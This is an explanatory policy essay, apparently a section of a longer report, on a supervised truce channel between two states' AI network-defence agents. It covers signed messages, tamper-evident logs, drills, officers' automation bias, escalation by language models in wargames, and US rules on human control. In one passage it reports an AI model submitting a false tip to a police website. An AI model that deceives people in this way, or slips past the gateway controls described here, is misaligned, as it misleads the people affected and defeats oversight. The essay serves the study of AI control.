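| Time since first probe | The agents | The duty officers |
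|---|---|---|
| 1 second before | A's agent sends a notice of a search | The notice sets off an alarm on both sides |
| 0 seconds | A's agent begins a slow scan | Are on their way to their screens |
| 4 seconds | The scan reaches a machine that controls part of the grid; B's agent cuts that link and asks for a pause | |
| 5 seconds | A's agent confirms and stops scanning | |
| 6 seconds | Both agents accept the standard truce | |
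| 3 minutes | Guard their own networks | Have read the messages and know that A began the scan |
| 9 minutes | | Renew the truce |
| 19 minutes | | Renew it again |
| 25 minutes | | Speak by telephone; B offers to look for the intruder itself |

B's agent didn't treat the notice as enough reason to let the scan continue, and the design doesn't require it to. The notice still helped because it woke the officers and described what A's agent was supposed to be doing.

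Now suppose A's government wants the truce only to get another look at the grid. Two minutes into the truce, A's scanners start again. B's gateway has recorded A's signed promise not to scan, and it now records probes from the machines the promise covers, so it declares a breach. B's agent cuts the remaining links to those machines but does not strike back, because only an officer can restore its power to do so. B's officers see the promise and the probes side by side and telephone A.

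A has learned whatever its scanners could collect before B cut the links. By holding back, B gave up only the chance to disable A's scanners, which was worth at most 2 units in the earlier example of a 10-unit attack.

Hidden cheating is harder to deal with. If the new probes come from a hijacked machine in a third country, B can't tell whether A or the intruder sent them. The Hague Regulations of 1907 offer a sensible model. If one party seriously violates an armistice, the other may denounce it and, in urgent cases, resume fighting at once. But if private persons break the terms on their own initiative, the injured side may only demand that they be punished or ask for compensation. B's agent should likewise block the hidden probes and leave the truce in place while people investigate. If A did send the probes, it might go unpunished, but it would gain little that it couldn't have gained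 without a truce, because B never stopped guarding its own machines.

The design can't stop A's human officers from waiting for the truce to run out and then ordering an attack. They could also order one without a channel.

### Keys, logs and drills

A signature proves that A's key signed a message, but not that A just sent it. An attacker could record a genuine "we are pausing" and send it again a month later. Each message should carry a serial number and the time, and the receiving gateway should reject any message that repeats a number or is more than two seconds old. The agent shouldn't hold the key. If the gateway keeps it in separate hardware, an intruder who takes over the agent can request any message on the list but can't forge others or copy the key. Officers should also be able to cancel a key by telephone, after a check that doesn't depend on the channel.

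Both gateways log every message in ordinary language, such as "02:14:07, A to B: we are pausing for 60 seconds". Each entry includes a short code calculated from all earlier entries, to make tampering visible. If A later deletes or changes a message, every later code in A's log stops matching the codes in B's. The officers can compare the latest code by telephone in less than a minute.

This shared log proves what the agents told each other, but not what their machines did, so each side also needs a private log of what its agent saw and did, and the reasons it gave. The officers can then check the promises against events without showing the other side everything they have detected.

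A and B should test the gateways together before they connect anything important. SIPRI's idea of a neutral test environment would suit this, since neither side would want to bring its agent into the other's network. The tests should include dead links, old messages sent again, clocks that disagree and a side that cheats. As a rule of thumb, if *n* independent tests produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*. After 300 clean tests, A and B could be fairly confident that the channel fails less than once in 100 incidents of the kind they had tested. That estimate wouldn't cover other kinds of incident, and a rival can always try something they hadn't tested.

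A new model needs new tests because it may treat the same messages differently. Until it passes, its gateway could allow only notices and requests to pause. The officers also need practice. Once a month, the two governments could run a drill on the live channel without warning them and record how long each side takes to answer.

### When the channel is silent or contradicts events

If the agents' routine signal stops in quiet times, both agents should lose the power to act against the other side's machines, and an officer should call the other side. B's agent should treat the silence as a fault to investigate, not as proof of an attack, since an intruder could cut the link to make A and B fight.

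If the link fails during a truce, the truce should run until its normal end. If it ended immediately, an outsider could restart the clash by cutting a cable. The officers could still renew the truce by telephone if they had agreed beforehand how to confirm each other's identity.

When a message conflicts with what the agent observes, the agent should act on what it observes. If A reports that it has stopped scanning but probes keep arriving, B's gateway could allow two seconds for those already in transit and then cancel the message. B's agent should then ignore any reassurance from A's agent until the incident ends or B's officers have spoken to A's. Otherwise A's agent could keep sending new notices to gain a few more seconds each time.

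### How well people supervise machines

This design relies on officers who notice errors and are willing to overrule the agent. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an incoming missile, and the battery's operators fired in self-defence. The British Ministry of Defence's accident summary (2004) listed several causes, including training that focused on generic threats rather than on recognising false alarms.

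Ten days later, a Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy jet. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the commander had ordered the crew to ready the launchers, but not to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. The crew had a veto in principle, but didn't understand that readying the launchers would allow the system to fire.

A task force of the Pentagon's Defense Science Board concluded in its *Patriot System Performance* report (2005) that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. It also pointed out that Patriots engaged only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 10,000 for a missile, it would have produced about four false alarms alongside the nine real ones. An officer who had seen it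 classify thousands of aircraft correctly would have had little reason to doubt the next classification.

Laboratory research supports this. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, students who had it responded correctly 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without an aid on the same events. Some students with the aid also followed its wrong advice even though reliable instruments contradicted it. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), found the problem among experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training or instructions can't prevent it.

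Requiring both officers to renew a truce is a weaker safeguard than it looks, because a harmful truce usually hurts only one side, and the other side's officer is happy to renew it. Suppose each officer misses the harm 41 per cent of the time, the rate at which the students missed unreported events. If both officers had reason to object and judged independently, a harmful truce would be renewed 17 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent if only one had reason to object. The students' rate won't apply exactly to trained officers, but two independent checks will still catch more harmful truces than one.

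The officers' screens should show the messages and events without a recommendation from the agent. Before renewing, an officer should also consult a source the agent doesn't control, such as an engineer at the grid company. The screen should show which powers the agent currently has and what each button would change, so that an officer can't authorize firing by pressing a button marked "ready".

The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law is more pessimistic. It warns that commanders with only minutes to respond may rely entirely on the machine's judgement, and that human involvement may only delay escalation if nothing halts the machines on both sides. It also suggests that people could add confusion and make matters worse. These are arguments rather than measurements, but the Patriot cases make them hard to dismiss. The arguments are a good reason to stop the agents before consulting officers,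 rather than asking officers to intervene while the agents are still fighting.

Checking afterwards works only if somebody looks in time. In July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The site marked the tip as spam, so it seems to have done little harm. But Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". A complete log would be of little use to A and B if nobody read it until two months after a truce.

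The channel carries so few messages that each one can set off an alarm, and nobody has to search thousands of records. But the false tip went through an ordinary public web form, and A's agent could also write to B through a file or a website. So each state also needs a conventional program that blocks its agent from contacting the other side except through the gateway.

### Whether approval after ten minutes is real

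When the officers decide whether to renew the truce, it has been in force for nine minutes and nobody is fighting. Renewing is easier to defend, because both agents recommended it and an officer who refuses may have to explain why the clash started again. Most people would renew, so their approval would be weak evidence that the terms were good.

The design makes refusal easier because neither agent regains its power to strike when a truce ends. An officer with doubts can therefore refuse without being certain that the other side is cheating.

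A's officer can decide what happens next but still can't undo what has already happened. If A's agent stopped looking for the intruder at 5 seconds, the intruder has had nearly nine minutes, in which it could have handed its access to somebody else many times over. Similarly, if the agents could trade server logs, B would keep its copy of A's logs whatever A's officer decided.

A fair test of each term in the standard truce is whether an officer could undo it within, say, an hour. Scanning can resume after a halt, although the side that stopped can't recover the lost time. But an officer couldn't undo handing over a log or letting the other side's inspectors into a network, so both are lasting concessions, which need approval beforehand.

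The two governments could also test whether their officers catch flawed truces before approving them. Some of the monthly drills could include a truce with an obvious flaw, such as probes continuing from a covered machine. If an officer renews nine of ten flawed truces, the approval is a formality. That officer's government should then shorten its truces or find out what its officers aren't seeing.

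### Instructions that make a model less aggressive

A principal can limit an agent's authority and also influence what it tries to do. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) tested how far a few sentences of instruction could reduce escalation. They adapted an earlier wargame in which a language model plays eight countries for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. They used Mistral 7B, a small open model with little safety training, and ran each version of the game ten times.

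| Change to the model's set-up | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| A summary of research on escalation, in about 50 words | Not quite 6 | 8% |
| Write privately about balancing aims against the risk of unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Write privately about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |
| Almost no randomness in the model's choices | 3.33 | 48% |

The summary included a warning that rivals might misread the model's actions, but the summary had little effect. Requiring the model to write about de-escalation before acting changed its behaviour much more. Lower randomness also made the games more alike, which would help A and B because tests predict an agent's behaviour better when it is consistent.

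Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but their results support a weaker claim. With the de-escalation instruction, escalation still rose over the 14 days, although the final day's score was 6.5 instead of 11.1. There were no nuclear actions in 80 country-games with the instruction, but they were already rare without it, averaging 0.08 per country in each game, or about six in total. By the rule of thumb for tests in which an event never occurs, zero in 80 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 4 per cent if the 80 are independent. Countries in the same game are not independent, so the true rate could be higher.

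Elbaum and Panter acknowledge that they used only one model and did not measure whether the countries achieved their aims. An agent that always gave in would have scored very well. Instructions can also work in the opposite direction, as the orders to Red did in League and Dawson's wargame.

The method would also take time in a fast incident. The instruction let the model write up to 250 words before it acted, and B's agent cuts the links after 4 seconds. B could have its agent cut the links without writing first, and write about de-escalation only before taking any step against A's machines. The instruction is worth using because it's easy to add and B doesn't need A's agreement. But B shouldn't give its agent wider powers because of the instruction, and A can't see whether B has included it.

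### What the rules require now

The best-known American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. *Human Responsibility Retained*, from the Lieber Institute at West Point, the US military academy, explains that in practice people must be able to understand a system, intervene in it and override it.

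The directive excludes "cyberspace capabilities", so it would not cover agents like A's and B's, but several of its rules would suit them. A weapon must complete its attack within a time and an area that match the commander's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or get input from the operator. Operators must have clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the right people must be able to audit the technology. After initial operational testing, the military must check that software changes haven't weakened critical safety features.

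The directive also allows for cases where approval is impractical because seconds matter. Most new autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a staffed base against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from this review if they fire only at objects such as missiles. The Pentagon therefore lets machines act first when they defend a known place against a narrow class of targets, which is close to letting B's agent cut B's own links. For other autonomous weapons, the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. A law summarised in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of such waivers.

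These rules may soon change. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered an update of the directive by 3 September and a review every year, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. The memorandum covers AI across the national security agencies, including AI that isn't part of a weapon. It requires systems to be controllable, which it defines as "the ability to monitor the operation and outcomes" and take corrective action. This requirement would apply to an American network-defence agent, but it doesn't specify whether a person must act before the agent does or may correct it afterwards.

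CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the update cover the software that selects targets and directs weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. Network-defence agents might still fall outside the rules unless the Pentagon also removed the exclusion for cyberspace. The Senate Armed Services Committee has proposed writing the standard of human judgement into law. Its draft of the 2027 defence bill, described in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, would also require designs that preserve "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force.

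The only specific commitment on human control between the United States and China is the 2024 statement by Biden and Xi on nuclear decisions. It has no definitions or inspections, and it doesn't mention ordinary network attacks or messages between machines. An agent could therefore help start a crisis without violating the commitment, as long as a person made the final nuclear decision. The American rules behind the commitment have also changed. The 2026 memorandum rescinded an earlier one from 2024 and its associated guidance, which had included a ban on using AI to remove people from nuclear decisions. A separate act of Congress still makes it American policy to require human action in carrying out such decisions.

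Other countries have no common rule to rely on. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* finds no global agreement on military AI, only several overlapping, non-binding frameworks, and notes that the European Union's AI Act excludes systems meant solely for military use. A and B would have to use their own agreement to require that truces expire, officers be reachable and logs match.
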